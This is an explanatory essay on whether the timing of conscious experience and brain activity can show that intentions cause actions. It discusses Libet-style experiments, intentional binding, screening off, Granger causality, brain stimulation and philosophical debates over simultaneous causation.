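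Better neuroscience might also settle the question. Suppose researchers found a kind of brain activity that occurred whenever people clearly experienced something and was absent when they clearly did not. They could then look for it in the first 200 milliseconds of color phi. Dennett and Kinsbourne would reply that researchers could identify such activity only by relying on reports, and that both accounts fit the reports in disputed cases. This reply is weakened by the fact that scientists do extend well-tested measures to cases they cannot check directly, but no one yet has such a measure of experience.

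The magnetic pulses that Lau and colleagues applied after a movement raise the same dispute. An Orwellian would say that people felt the urge before moving and that the pulse then altered their memory of when they felt it. A Stalinesque theorist would say that the brain had not finished producing the experience when the pulse arrived. On either view, clock reports cannot establish the order of events within an interval that the brain is still revising, and in that experiment the interval was about as long as Libet's gap.

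The dispute matters less as the gap between events grows. Nobody doubts that people can experience events hours apart in order, and this kind of revision could not plausibly span the several seconds in Soon and colleagues' experiment.

### Awareness after the stimulus has gone

An experience might also begin well after the event it is about. In 2013, Claire Sergent and colleagues briefly showed people a striped patch so faint that they often missed it. After the patch disappeared, a cue drew their attention to one side of the screen. When the cue was on the side where the patch had been, people were better at saying which way the stripes had tilted, and they reported seeing the patch more clearly. This happened even when the cue came 400 milliseconds after the patch.

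Sergent and colleagues concluded that the late cue could trigger a conscious perception that would not otherwise have occurred. If so, whether and when someone becomes aware of a patch can depend on an event almost half a second after the patch appears. An Orwellian could reply that people had seen the patch faintly all along and that the cue kept the memory from fading. Improved accuracy alone would not rule this out, because better memory would also improve accuracy.

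Recordings from inside the brain have not given a single time for experience either. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 studies, mostly of epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. Many compared brain activity when people did and did not perceive the same faint or hidden stimulus. The time at which the activity began to differ varied widely.

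| Signal that differed when people perceived the stimulus | Start after the stimulus |
|---|---|
| Activity in the right frontal cortex, for sounds | 25 ms |
| Negative wave in auditory and frontal cortex, for tones (one patient) | 100 ms |
| Activity in higher visual areas, for pictures | 150 ms |
| Activity in the thalamus, for faint striped patterns | 200 ms |
| Activity in the thalamus, for faint faces | 250 ms |
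| Late return of activity in several areas, including primary visual cortex, for faces | over 600 ms |

Even among the visual studies, the estimates differ by about 450 milliseconds, more than the gap in Libet's experiment. Some of the difference comes from different stimuli and recording sites. But Stockart and colleagues emphasize another problem, which better electrodes cannot solve. Activity that differs between seen and unseen stimuli may be the basis of the experience, but it may also be a process that prepares for it, such as attention, or one that follows it, such as remembering the stimulus or getting ready to report it.

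Some researchers try to remove the consequences of an experience by not asking people to report it. Stockart and colleagues trained a program to recognize the brain activity that went with reporting a face. In a session where people only looked, the program could still tell stronger faces from weaker ones by activity in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, but not by activity in frontal or parietal areas. This suggests that the ventral activity does not merely reflect reporting, but it could still be an unconscious step toward seeing the face. The review notes that researchers have done less work on excluding such earlier steps.

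The time before an experience is just as hard to divide up. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different picture and people's experience switches between them. Activity in visual cortex neurons indicated which picture people would see next up to 1.5 seconds before they reported the switch. One review treats this as evidence of unconscious activity before the change. But part of that interval must be the time people take to notice the switch and press a button, and there is no independent way to tell how much.

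Similar recordings exist for intentions. In a 2025 study of one paralyzed patient with a brain implant, *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, the felt intention to move largely coincided with activity in the primary motor cortex and tended to follow activity in premotor and parietal areas. The researchers note that their findings are correlations and that the reported times of urges are uncertain. Finer recordings would show more exactly when neurons fired, but the researchers would still be comparing that time with a reported one.

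### When causal belief shapes felt order

Experiments on actions and their effects suggest that people's sense of when things happened and their judgments about what caused what influence each other. Most uses of felt time as evidence assume that people first register when things happened and then judge what caused what.

In 2002, Haggard and two colleagues asked people to press a key that produced a tone a quarter of a second later, and to report the time of either the press or the tone using a Libet clock. Compared with trials in which the press or the tone occurred alone, people placed the press about 15 milliseconds later and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, which brought the two reported times closer together. This did not happen when the researchers made the finger twitch involuntarily with a magnetic pulse. They called the effect intentional binding and took it to reflect the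 link between a voluntary action and its result.

Later experiments suggest that the belief in a cause matters more than the intention. Han and colleagues describe one by Marc Buehner in which people had to anticipate a flash that came a fixed time after a starting event. They responded sooner when they had started the interval themselves than when a light had started it. They also responded sooner than with the light when a machine had started the interval by pressing a lever, even though they then had no intention and only saw a cause.

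NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) describes a virtual reality experiment in which people either pressed a button themselves or kept their hand still while a virtual hand pressed it. Binding occurred in both cases, although people felt more responsible for the tone when they had moved. The researchers concluded that intentional binding is one example of a general tendency to bring causally related events together, and that finding it does not show that intentions are involved.

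Beliefs about causes may not explain all of the effect. Han and colleagues describe other explanations based on attention, prediction and eye movements. In one study, people made fewer eye movements toward the pointer between a keypress and the tone it caused, which led them to place the tone closer to the press. In another, people learned only after pressing whether they would have to date the press or the tone, and they gave almost the same time for both. However, binding also appears when people estimate intervals without a clock, so eye movements toward a pointer cannot explain all of it.

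The felt order of two events can even reverse. If people get used to a short delay between pressing a key and seeing a flash, and the delay then disappears, the flash can seem to come before the press. For a moment it seems to have happened by itself, even though they know they caused it.

Using the felt order of events as evidence of causation therefore risks arguing in a circle. Suppose people believe that their urges cause their movements, and this belief shifts the felt time of the urge toward the movement. The urge would then seem to come just before the movement partly because of the belief, so this timing could not independently support the belief. The same shift would make W, the reported time of the urge, too late and widen the apparent gap between the readiness potential and the urge. That gap therefore could not independently support the opposite conclusion, that urges do not cause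 movements.

This circularity matters only for small intervals. Binding usually shifts felt times by tens of milliseconds, which is too little to make a doorbell seem to ring before a visitor has walked up the path. But at the short intervals in Libet's experiment, a theory of action also has to explain the felt order of urge and movement.

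## Can the order of events tell a cause from a by-product?

Suppose researchers could date an experience without any of the errors that affect Libet's clock, and they found that early brain activity always came first, then the experience, then the action. This order would fit an experience that causes the action as well as one that is only a by-product.

### Two arrangements with the same order

In this made-up example, N is the early brain activity, E is the experience and A is the action. N occurs on half of all trials. E then occurs on 90 percent of the trials with N and 10 percent of the trials without it.

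If the three events form a chain, N affects A only through E. People act in 90 percent of the trials with the experience and 10 percent of the trials without it, so they act in 82 percent of the trials with N (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82) and 18 percent of the trials without N (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18).

If N is a common cause, it affects E and A separately. People act on 82 percent of trials with N and 18 percent of trials without it, whether or not they have the experience.

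A researcher who knew only the order of events and how often the action followed the brain activity could not tell these arrangements apart. Finding that people act more often after having the experience would not be enough either, because both arrangements produce that pattern. In the chain, people act on 90 percent of trials with E and 10 percent of trials without it. With the common cause, they act on about 76 percent of trials with E and 24 percent of trials without it, because N probably occurred on trials with E.

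The difference appears when we sort 1,000 trials by both N and E.

| N occurs? | E occurs? | Trials | Actions in the chain | Actions with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 450 | 405 | 369 |
| Yes | No | 50 | 5 | 41 |
| No | Yes | 50 | 45 | 9 |
| No | No | 450 | 45 | 81 |

In the chain, among the 500 trials on which N occurred, people act on 405 of the 450 with the experience but on only 5 of the 50 without it. With the common cause, they act on 82 percent of these trials whether or not they have the experience.

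### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this pattern in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956, three years after his death. One event screens off a second from a third if, once we know whether the first occurred, learning about the second does not help us predict the third. When N is the common cause of E and A, N screens off E from A.

Reichenbach's common cause principle is about events that occur together more often than chance would predict. In symbols, P(X and Y) > P(X) × P(Y), where P stands for probability. According to the principle, either one of the events causes the other, or an earlier event C causes both and screens them off from each other:

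P(X and Y, given C) = P(X, given C) × P(Y, given C)

The same must hold when C does not occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes his example of a touring theatre company. The leading man and the leading lady each fall ill on 17 percent of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 3 percent of nights, but both are ill on 7.3 percent because they eat at the same restaurants. On one night in ten the food is bad, and each then has an 80 percent chance of falling ill, compared with 10 percent on other nights.

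Someone who learns that the leading lady is ill should raise their estimate of the chance that the leading man is ill from 17 to 43 percent. But someone who already knows that the food was bad should put that chance at 80 percent, whether or not she is ill.

Even when both actors are ill, there is a 12 percent chance that the food was fine and they fell ill for separate reasons. The principle therefore supports conclusions about what usually links two kinds of event, but not about what happened on a particular night. Similarly, a pattern across hundreds of wrist movements would not show what caused any one of them.

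Reichenbach and the philosopher Patrick Suppes used screening off to define a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition*, their theory counts an event as a cause if it makes a later event more probable and no earlier or simultaneous event screens it off from that later event. E passes this test in the chain but fails it in the common-cause case, because there N comes earlier and screens it off.

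The timing requirement matters because an intermediate step can also screen off a genuine cause. In the chain, people who have the experience act on 90 percent of trials whether or not N occurred, so E screens off N from A. N is still a cause of the action, and it passes the test because E came after N.

Order also helps to settle the direction of causation when researchers combine it with the right probabilities. If E screens off N from A, the probabilities fit a chain from N through E to A, the reverse chain, and an arrangement in which E causes both N and A. Only the chain from N to A fits the order in which the events occurred, assuming that causes do not come after their effects.

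### Causes that nobody recorded

These inferences are safe only if researchers have recorded every event that directly causes two or more of the other recorded events. Philosophers call this condition causal sufficiency, and brain experiments almost never meet it.

Suppose N tends to produce a second brain event, M, which nobody records. M occurs on 90 percent of the trials with N and 10 percent of those without it. Whenever M occurs, the person has the experience, and M also moves the hand 90 percent of the time. Without M, the person has no experience and acts 10 percent of the time. This produces exactly the same numbers as the chain in the table, although the experience causes nothing. An epiphenomenalist could accept all the data and say that researchers had attributed M's effect to E.

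Errors in people's reports can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose N causes the experience and the experience causes the action, but people misreport whether they had the experience on one trial in five. When they report the experience, they act 88 percent of the time if N occurred and only 35 percent of the time if it did not. N seems to affect the action without going through the experience, but the rates differ only because a report of the experience is more likely to be correct when N occurred.

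Reports of intention could also depend directly on early brain activity. *Tuning into the brain*, which analyzes five earlier experiments on movement and intention, proposes that the readiness potential may be one source of information for these reports and may sometimes trigger them, rather than causing the intention or the action. If so, a close link between the readiness potential and the reports might reveal more about how people arrive at their answers than about what causes their movements.

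Libet's experiment did not provide the data for a table like the one above, because his team saw the readiness potential only in averages over trials that ended in a movement.

### Granger causality

The economist Clive Granger proposed a different way to use order in 1969. It applies to series of measurements taken over time, such as prices or the activity of two brain areas. One series, X, "Granger-causes" another, Y, if the past values of X help to predict Y better than the past values of Y do alone. In the simplest version, researchers fit an equation like this:

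Y now = a + b × (previous Y) + c × (previous X) + error

If c is reliably different from zero, X Granger-causes Y. In practice, researchers usually include several earlier values of each series. X has to contribute information that Y's own history does not contain, so coming before Y is not enough.

Despite its name, Granger causality measures prediction. A falling barometer can Granger-cause a storm, because its readings help to predict the weather.

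The method can also go wrong when one hidden source drives two signals at different speeds. Suppose the source takes a random value every second. Signal X copies that value one second later, and signal Y copies it three seconds later.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden source | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Signal X | – | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
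| Signal Y | – | – | – | 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Anyone watching X can predict Y perfectly two seconds ahead. X is 3 at second 7, so Y will be 3 at second 9. Y's past values don't help predict it, because the source is random. X therefore Granger-causes Y as strongly as possible, but unplugging X would not change Y.

Recording the source would solve the problem, because its value three seconds ago predicts Y perfectly and X would add nothing to the prediction. Granger recognized this and defined causality in terms of all the information available, but in practice researchers can use only the signals they have recorded.

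Brain scans that track blood oxygen can also show activity in the wrong order, because blood vessels respond faster in some regions than in others. A region whose vessels respond quickly may appear to become active before a region whose neurons were active first.

Granger causality would be hard to apply to experience even with perfect recordings. It requires a long series of measurements of both factors, but people in Libet-style experiments report one urge per trial, after it has passed. Researchers can use the method to study how signals in different parts of the brain predict one another, but they still have to connect those signals to what the person felt.

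### Breathing and the readiness potential

Researchers who study the readiness potential recently corrected a similar mistake. Several studies had linked its size to the phase of a person's breathing, which suggested that breathing might influence the brain's preparation for movement. *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase* (Jeay-Bizot, Schurger and colleagues, September 2026) showed that the link came from the method of analysis.

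The readiness potential grows as a movement approaches, and people are more likely to move at some points in the breathing cycle than at others. If someone usually starts to breathe out just before pressing a key, most recordings from the last half-second before the press, when the potential is large, will come from breathing out. Recordings from two seconds before the press, when the potential is small, will include more breathing in. A researcher who sorts the recordings by breathing phase will therefore find a larger potential during breathing out, even if breathing has no effect on it.

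The team analyzed the original study's data, new recordings, and simulated data known to contain no link. The original method found a link even in the simulated data. The researchers then grouped the trials by the phase of breathing at the moment of movement. This removed the effect of differences in how close the movement was, and the apparent link disappeared. Further statistical tests gave positive evidence that there was no effect, at least while people breathed naturally.

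In Reichenbach's terms, closeness to the movement screens off breathing from the readiness potential, meaning that the two are not correlated once that closeness is held fixed. The movement is not their common cause, because it comes after them. Researchers produced the correlation by lining up the recordings at the movement and then pooling different moments from each trial.

Slowly changing signals can be correlated without any causal link. The encyclopedia's article on Reichenbach describes an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over several centuries. Years with higher sea levels therefore tend to have more expensive bread. The readiness potential also changes slowly, so researchers should expect many other slow signals to appear linked to it.

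Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, argue that no method based on data alone can establish causation, so researchers also need to describe the mechanism that carries the effect. This is too strong if it means that correlations never help, because correlations and the order of events together can favor a causal chain over a common cause if no important variable is missing. But researchers need something other than the correlations to know that none is missing, such as knowledge of the mechanism.

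### Changing one event instead of watching it

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by intervening, which means changing one factor from outside while leaving alone the other routes by which the outcome could change. In the worked example, the best intervention would be to block the experience after N has occurred.

| What researchers do | Actions in the chain | Actions with the common cause |
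|---|---|---|
| Observe trials with N | 82% | 82% |
| Let N occur but block E | 10% | 82% |
| Prevent N but produce E | 90% | 18% |
| Prevent N and leave E to follow naturally | 18% | 18% |

Blocking the experience reduces actions to 10 percent in the chain but makes no difference if N is a common cause. Producing the experience without N distinguishes the two arrangements equally well. Preventing N, as in the last row, cannot distinguish them, because it makes the experience and the action less common in both. An intervention has to change the experience without also changing the brain activity that might cause the action by another route.

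Observing that someone lacks the experience is different from blocking it. If N causes both the experience and the action, people act on only 24 percent of trials without the experience, because N is usually missing too. But if researchers block the experience when N has occurred, people still act 82 percent of the time.

The hypnosis experiments that Oakley and Halligan cite, in which people moved without experiencing an intention, come fairly close to the case in the second row. But if hypnosis changed more than the experience, then it did not leave the other routes unchanged, as an intervention must.

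### What brain stimulation changed

Neurosurgeons can make a more direct change by passing electric current through the brains of awake patients, which they do to map the areas they need to avoid damaging. In *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991) reported results from 13 patients with epilepsy who had electrodes on the inner surface of the brain. The patients named objects on cards while the surgeons stimulated one site after another for up to five seconds, gradually increasing the current.

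The team stimulated 299 sites and got a response at 129 of them. At 81 sites, the patients moved. At 15 sites, four patients reported an urge to move or a feeling that a movement was about to happen. At six sites, three patients felt a movement that the observers could not see. One patient said, "I feel my arm is moving," but the arm was still.

Increasing the current at a site where stimulation had produced an urge sometimes produced a movement, though not always the one the patient had felt an urge to make. In one patient, 4 milliamperes produced an urge to move the right leg inward, and 5 milliamperes at the same site turned the right shoulder. At other such sites, increasing the current produced no movement.

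The artificial urge was to move the leg, but the stronger current moved the shoulder. If the urge had been a step toward the movement, the two would probably have matched more closely, so the mismatch suggests that the urge did not help cause the movement. This is weak evidence about ordinary movements, because a stronger current can activate more tissue. Urges can also have effects without leading to movement, since people often feel an urge and do not act on it.

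In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) stimulated two regions in seven patients during brain surgery. One was the inferior parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain. When they stimulated it on the right side, patients felt a strong intention and desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulation on the left gave them the intention to move their lips and talk. With a stronger current, patients believed they had made these movements, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity.

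When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, farther forward, the patients' mouths and limbs did move, but the patients firmly denied it.

Discover magazine quotes patients in the parietal group. Asked whether he had moved, a 76-year-old man answered, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth." After a stronger current, a 42-year-old man exclaimed that his hand had moved. Desmurget suggested that the stronger current might have activated areas that simulate how an intended movement should unfold. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives a similar account, in which the desire to move arises both from frontal areas linked to carrying out movements and from parietal areas linked to predicting how they will feel.

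| Area stimulated | Urge or intention | Actual movement | Belief about movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplementary motor area, weak current (Fried, Katz and colleagues) | Yes, at 15 sites | None at that current in most cases | Felt movement, at six other sites |
| Parietal cortex, weaker current (Desmurget and colleagues) | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Parietal cortex, stronger current (Desmurget and colleagues) | Yes, at weaker currents | None | Patients believed they had moved |
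| Premotor cortex (Desmurget and colleagues) | None reported | Yes | Patients denied having moved |

These surgeons provided much stronger evidence than Libet's experiment that brain activity can cause an urge, because they produced the activity and urges followed. Libet's team only found activity that came before the urge.

The evidence that urges do not cause movements is much weaker. The patients whose limbs moved after premotor stimulation show that awareness of a movement is not necessary for making it. Intentions could still contribute to ordinary movements, because the premotor cortex may come into play after the intention, like the seventh domino in a row of ten. Pushing the seventh makes the tenth fall and leaves the fifth standing, but the fifth is still a cause of the tenth's fall when someone pushes the first.

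The parietal results might look like the third row of the table of interventions, in which researchers produce the experience without the usual early activity. The patients felt an intention to move but did not move, as one would expect if intentions are by-products. The same could happen if intentions cause movement only when other conditions are met, since a patient on an operating table has good reason not to act on a sudden desire to move.

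Stimulation also affects many neurons, and these may influence movement, attention and memory as well as the urge. If surgeons removed an urge with electric current and the movement stopped too, they would not know whether losing the urge had stopped the movement or whether the current had interrupted a brain event that caused both. Desmurget, Richard and colleagues (2018), in *Selective Inhibition of Volitional Hand Movements*, found that stimulating another part of the parietal cortex could inhibit voluntary hand movements, but this does not show whether an experience normally helps to produce them.

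More precise electrodes would reduce some of these problems, because they could avoid neighboring tissue and leave more of the early activity in place. It is harder to say whether anyone could ever change an experience without changing its neural basis. Ohmura and colleagues compare this to changing an electrical recording from the scalp without changing the neural activity that produces it.

### Acting without noticing

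Researchers can also look for similar actions that people sometimes notice and sometimes do not. In *Neural mechanisms of awareness of action* (Jin, Agdali and colleagues, July 2026), people played Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide blocks around a board. At intervals, a quiz interrupted the game to test whether they could report the action they had just performed. Meanwhile, 256 electrodes recorded electrical activity at the scalp.

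People sometimes could not report what they had just done. Jin and colleagues found a positive signal over the front of the brain that began about 100 milliseconds before the action and peaked as the person acted. This signal was larger before actions that people could report. Signals after those actions were also larger, including the N140, a negative wave associated with awareness of touch.

Awareness of an action might therefore depend on processes before the action, after it, or both. The difference in signal before the action does not show that the earlier signal caused the awareness. Greater attention might have both increased that signal and made the person more likely to notice the action. The later signals could be part of becoming aware or consequences of it.

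Another possible explanation is that someone may notice an action but forget it before the quiz. People were less often aware of an action when the quiz came later (the average correlation between the delay and the rate of awareness was −0.51). The researchers compared short and long delays to check that forgetting did not explain the differences in brain activity.

If the "unaware" actions really were unaware, the study shows that people can make purposeful moves in a game without being aware of having made them. But it examined awareness of an action that had just happened, whereas Libet's participants reported awareness of an urge to act. Someone might consciously intend to slide a block and then fail to register having done so. The study also compared conditions that occurred naturally, so it does not show how an aware action would have changed, if at all, had researchers removed only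 the awareness.

### When people judge causes by timing

People use the order of events to judge whether they caused something, and experimenters can exploit this. In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Wheatley (1999) imagine someone in a park on a windless day who thinks a certain branch is about to move, and then it does. If this happened repeatedly, the person would start to feel responsible for moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley argue that the feeling of having willed an action arises in much the same way.

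To test this, they asked 51 students to share control of a computer mouse with someone who seemed to be another student but was working for the researchers. Both put their fingertips on a small board attached to the mouse, and together they moved the pointer in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small toys. About every 30 seconds, the students heard music through headphones, which signaled them to stop the pointer. They then rated how much they had intended the stop, from 0 to 100 percent.

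The students also heard words, which the researchers described as a mild distraction, while the researchers' assistant secretly heard instructions. On four trials, the assistant steered the pointer to a particular toy, such as a swan, and forced a stop there. The student heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

Students rated the forced stops at 52 percent on average, close to the 56 percent they gave stops the assistant had left to them. The ratings were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. Having the thought shortly before the stop apparently made the students feel more responsible for it, even though someone else had made it.

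Wegner and Wheatley checked whether the words might have led the students to help steer. On trials when the assistant did not force a stop, students who heard the name of a toy stopped on average 7.60 centimeters from it. The distance was 7.83 centimeters when the word named something that was not in the picture, and the difference was not significant. The students may still have helped on some forced trials, but Wegner and Wheatley found no sign that the words drew their hands toward the toys.

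The evidence for the effect of timing is modest. The assistant could not always force the stop, so the researchers had only 27 to 40 usable ratings for each interval, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four intervals. The effect narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students also said that they often searched the picture for the toy they had heard named, which might have contributed to their feeling that they had meant to stop there.

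Reimer (2020), in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, objects that the students may not have been judging whether their thoughts caused anything. Two people were pushing the mouse and adjusting to each other, so a student could reasonably have wondered how much their own hand contributed to the stop. Reimer thinks this explains why the ratings for forced and unforced stops were so similar.

This reading of the average ratings is plausible, but it does not by itself explain why the timing of the word mattered. Perhaps hearing "swan" just before the stop made students think their hand had pushed toward the swan. They would then have misjudged the effect of a hand movement instead of the effect of a thought, but the timing of the thought would still have influenced their judgment.

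Later experiments found similar errors in very different situations. In *Everyday Magical Powers*, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues found that people who were first led to think ill of someone were more likely to believe they had harmed that person with a voodoo hex. Spectators who had positive thoughts before a basketball player took his shots were more likely to feel they had influenced his success. In *The apparent action causation*, Pailhès and Kuhn use a magician's technique for controlling a spectator's choice to study a related illusion, in which people believe their own action led to the outcome.

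These findings are a good reason to distrust the feeling of having caused something, but not to conclude that thoughts never cause actions. Wegner and Wheatley compare the feeling to a correlation that might be due to a third factor, and they accept that it can be an inconclusive sign that the mind is causing an action. Yet they also conclude that we are wrong to believe that our conscious thoughts cause our actions. The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because they designed it so that someone else would stop the pointer.

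The experimenters knew who had caused the stop because they had instructed the assistant, but the students knew only that a thought had come shortly before it.

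## Must a cause come before its effect?

Haggard's version of the argument from temporal order relies on the principle that a cause cannot occur after its effect. A stronger principle, that a cause must occur before its effect, also excludes causes that are simultaneous with their effects. Someone who accepts only the weaker principle can allow an experience to cause something that happens at the same time.

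### Hume's argument for priority

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of probability; and of the idea of cause and effect*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that the idea of causation includes the cause coming before its effect. He admitted that this was controversial.

Hume's maxim was that if something exists for a while in its complete form without producing an effect, it is not the whole cause of that effect, because something else must have set it off. A match that lies in a box for a year is not the whole cause of the flame. If one cause could act at the very moment it came into existence, then any cause that delayed, even for an instant, could have acted sooner, so by the maxim it would not be a whole cause. All whole causes would then be simultaneous with their effects. If a spark is simultaneous with a flame, the flame with the smoke and the smoke with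 the alarm, then the spark is simultaneous with the alarm. Every chain of causes would collapse into a single moment, which Hume called "the utter annihilation of time".

Hansson Wahlberg (2017), in *Meso-level Objects, Powers, and Simultaneous Causation*, rejects simultaneous causation in most cases but thinks that Hume went too far. Some causes could precede their effects while others do not, although this means giving up the maxim Hume relies on. Or each cause could be simultaneous with its own effect, with many such pairs spread through time and no causal links between the pairs. Hume told readers who found his argument unsatisfactory that the matter was "of no great importance".

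### The ball on the cushion

In the Second Analogy of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argued that events follow one another according to causal rules. He then noticed a difficulty with cases like a hot stove warming a room, where the stove and the warmth exist at the same time. He thought that most natural causes are simultaneous with their effects, and that we notice a sequence only because a cause cannot complete its effect in one moment.

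Kant's best-known example of a cause that exists at the same time as its effect is a lead ball that makes a hollow in a cushion. We can still tell that the ball is the cause, because a hollow follows when we lay the ball on a smooth cushion, but no lead ball follows when a cushion already has a hollow. Kant concluded that causation involves an order in time but not necessarily a lapse of time.

Kant still used time to identify the cause, since his test depends on what follows when someone puts the ball on the cushion. A critic could add that the cushion takes a moment to give way. To answer that, defenders of simultaneous causation have to look more closely at how one object pushes another.

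### Forces and accelerations

Huemer and Kovitz (2003) argue in *Causation as Simultaneous and Continuous* that every cause is simultaneous with its direct effect. They appeal to physical laws such as Newton's second law, F = ma, which relates the force on a body at a given time to its acceleration at that time.

Suppose someone pushes a 1-kilogram trolley, initially at rest, with a steady force of 2 newtons for three seconds. Newton's second law includes no delay between force and acceleration, so the trolley accelerates at 2 meters per second every second for as long as the push lasts. Its speed rises from zero to 6 meters per second. The acceleration is the direct effect and happens at the same time as the push, while the final speed takes the whole push to build up.

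This gives Huemer and Kovitz an answer to Hume. They accept that his argument works if time consists, as he believed, of indivisible moments that follow one another. But if time is continuous, no instant has a next one, because between any two instants there are always others. A chain of simultaneous causes can then take time. If a stretched spring pulls the trolley, the spring's length at any moment determines the force at that moment, and the force determines the acceleration. The acceleration changes the trolley's position only gradually, and as the position changes, so do the spring's length and the force.

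They also argue that a cause cannot be over before its direct effect begins. They assume, as Hume did, that nothing can act directly at a time when it does not exist. Suppose a cause lasts for one second and its effect occupies the next second. The first half of the cause ended half a second before the effect began, so it cannot have acted on the effect directly. The same is true of the first half of whatever remains, however short. If time is continuous, every stretch of the cause has an earlier part that ends before the effect begins, so the cause as a whole cannot act on the effect directly.

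### A process that can be interrupted

The philosophers Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum reach a similar conclusion in *Getting Causes from Powers* (2011). On their view, properties are powers, or dispositions to bring about certain changes. Sugar has the power to dissolve in water, and water has the power to dissolve sugar. Dropping the sugar into the water only brings these powers together. The dissolving starts as soon as they meet and continues for as long as they act together.

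Nolan (2023), in *Efficient Explanations*, defends this view with the example of sugar that is strained out of water when half of it has dissolved. If causation links two events, the sugar's entry into the water and its complete dissolving, then the first event has no effect, because the second never happened. Yet the water clearly did something to the sugar. If causation is a process, it continued until the sugar was strained out.

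If someone interrupts the process when half the sugar has dissolved, a defender of the two-event account can say that the effect was the dissolving of that half. Nolan objects that the account would then have to analyze the causation in the interrupted process differently from the causation in the identical first half of a completed one. This seems a minor problem, since we often describe the same thing in more than one way.

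The process view is more useful as a reminder that some causes have to keep operating. Someone carrying a hot dish to the table may grip it until they get there or the pain becomes too much. If the intention to hold on helps sustain the grip, it can do so throughout the walk, and we learn little by asking whether it came before the first muscle contraction. But the powers view does not establish whether the intention, or the experience of intending, helps sustain the grip.

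### The defense of sequence

Mumford and Anjum argue that unless an effect begins as soon as its causes are in place, there must be a gap between them. Something further would then have to end the gap, and that would be the missing part of the cause. Hansson Wahlberg replies that they overlook a third possibility. A cause could last up to and including noon, and its effect could occupy every instant after noon. The two would never coexist, yet no time would pass between them.

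This removes the gap between the cause as a whole and the effect as a whole. It does not fully answer Huemer and Kovitz, because any instant of the effect, such as a thousandth of a second after noon, still comes some time after the cause has ended. Someone who holds that causes come before their effects could say that the earlier parts of the effect carry the influence to the later ones. A cause would then act on a later moment only through an intermediate cause.

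Extended events can also overlap without being simultaneous. Nolan considers a case in which someone pours salt into water for two minutes, and the salt dissolves between the first minute and the fifth. He argues that part of the effect precedes part of the cause, because some salt dissolves at the first minute, before the person pours the salt added at the second. The natural reply is that each grain enters the water before it dissolves. Nolan answers that a grain also takes time to dissolve, so the same problem arises for each grain.

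Nothing travels faster than light, so a cause cannot be simultaneous with an effect some distance away. For example, when a locomotive starts to pull a wagon, the coupling stretches slightly and the wagon moves a little later. Simultaneous causation is therefore plausible only where the cause and effect are in the same place.

Hansson Wahlberg raises a further problem for the idea that objects pass powers to one another. Suppose a rolling billiard ball passes its momentum to a ball at rest. If the first ball still has all its momentum when the second acquires it, the total doubles, which violates conservation of momentum. Huemer and Kovitz avoid this by treating the collision as a process in which one ball loses momentum at the rate the other gains it. Mumford and Anjum cannot easily adopt this account, because the cause would then be a loss, and they deny that absences are causes.

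He also doubts that simultaneous causes can explain how the world gets from one state to the next. If the water causes only the dissolving that is going on now, something else must explain why half the sugar is left a minute later. Huemer and Kovitz's equations let us calculate a later state by adding up the changes since an earlier one. But the earlier state is then part of the explanation, which is much of what a defender of sequential causation wants. Silva's *Making Sense of Simultaneity* defends Mumford and Anjum and argues that sequential accounts cannot deal with the possibility of prevention, because if a cause is over before its effect begins, something could still stop the effect. One could answer that a cause need not guarantee its effect. Lighting a fuse can cause an explosion even though someone could have cut the fuse while it burned.

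For actions, the time signals take to travel through the body matters more than this dispute. A signal takes about 20 or 30 milliseconds to get from the hand to the cortex, and signals from the cortex to the hand also take time. So an intention that arose in the brain 5 milliseconds before the first muscle activity would be too late to start it, even though it came first. W, at 150 to 200 milliseconds before the movement, leaves enough time.

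### If time does not pick out the cause, what does?

If a cause and its effect can be simultaneous, something other than their order has to distinguish them. Huemer and Kovitz point out that the arrangement of bodies around an object determines its acceleration, but not vice versa. A falling stone and a car whose driver is pressing the gas pedal can both accelerate at 9.8 meters per second squared, even though the bodies around them are arranged differently. Huemer and Kovitz therefore count the arrangement as the cause.

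A simple difference-making test does not help identify the cause when each event determines the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) describes a lake that freezes after a night of severe frost. Without the frost there would have been no ice, but in those circumstances it also seems true that without the ice there would have been no frost. By this test, the ice would also be a cause of the frost.

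Intervention shows that the cold causes the ice, and not the reverse. Warming the night air would prevent the ice, but preventing the ice with a heater in the lake would leave the night just as cold. Kant's example of a lead ball on a cushion works the same way, since pressing a hollow into the cushion with a fist does not produce a lead ball.

The method also works when causation runs in both directions. Pushing down either end of a seesaw raises the other, so movement at each end can cause movement at the other. Which end was the cause on a given occasion depends on which one somebody pushed. If two playing cards lean against each other, removing either makes the other fall, so each helps to hold the other up at the same time.

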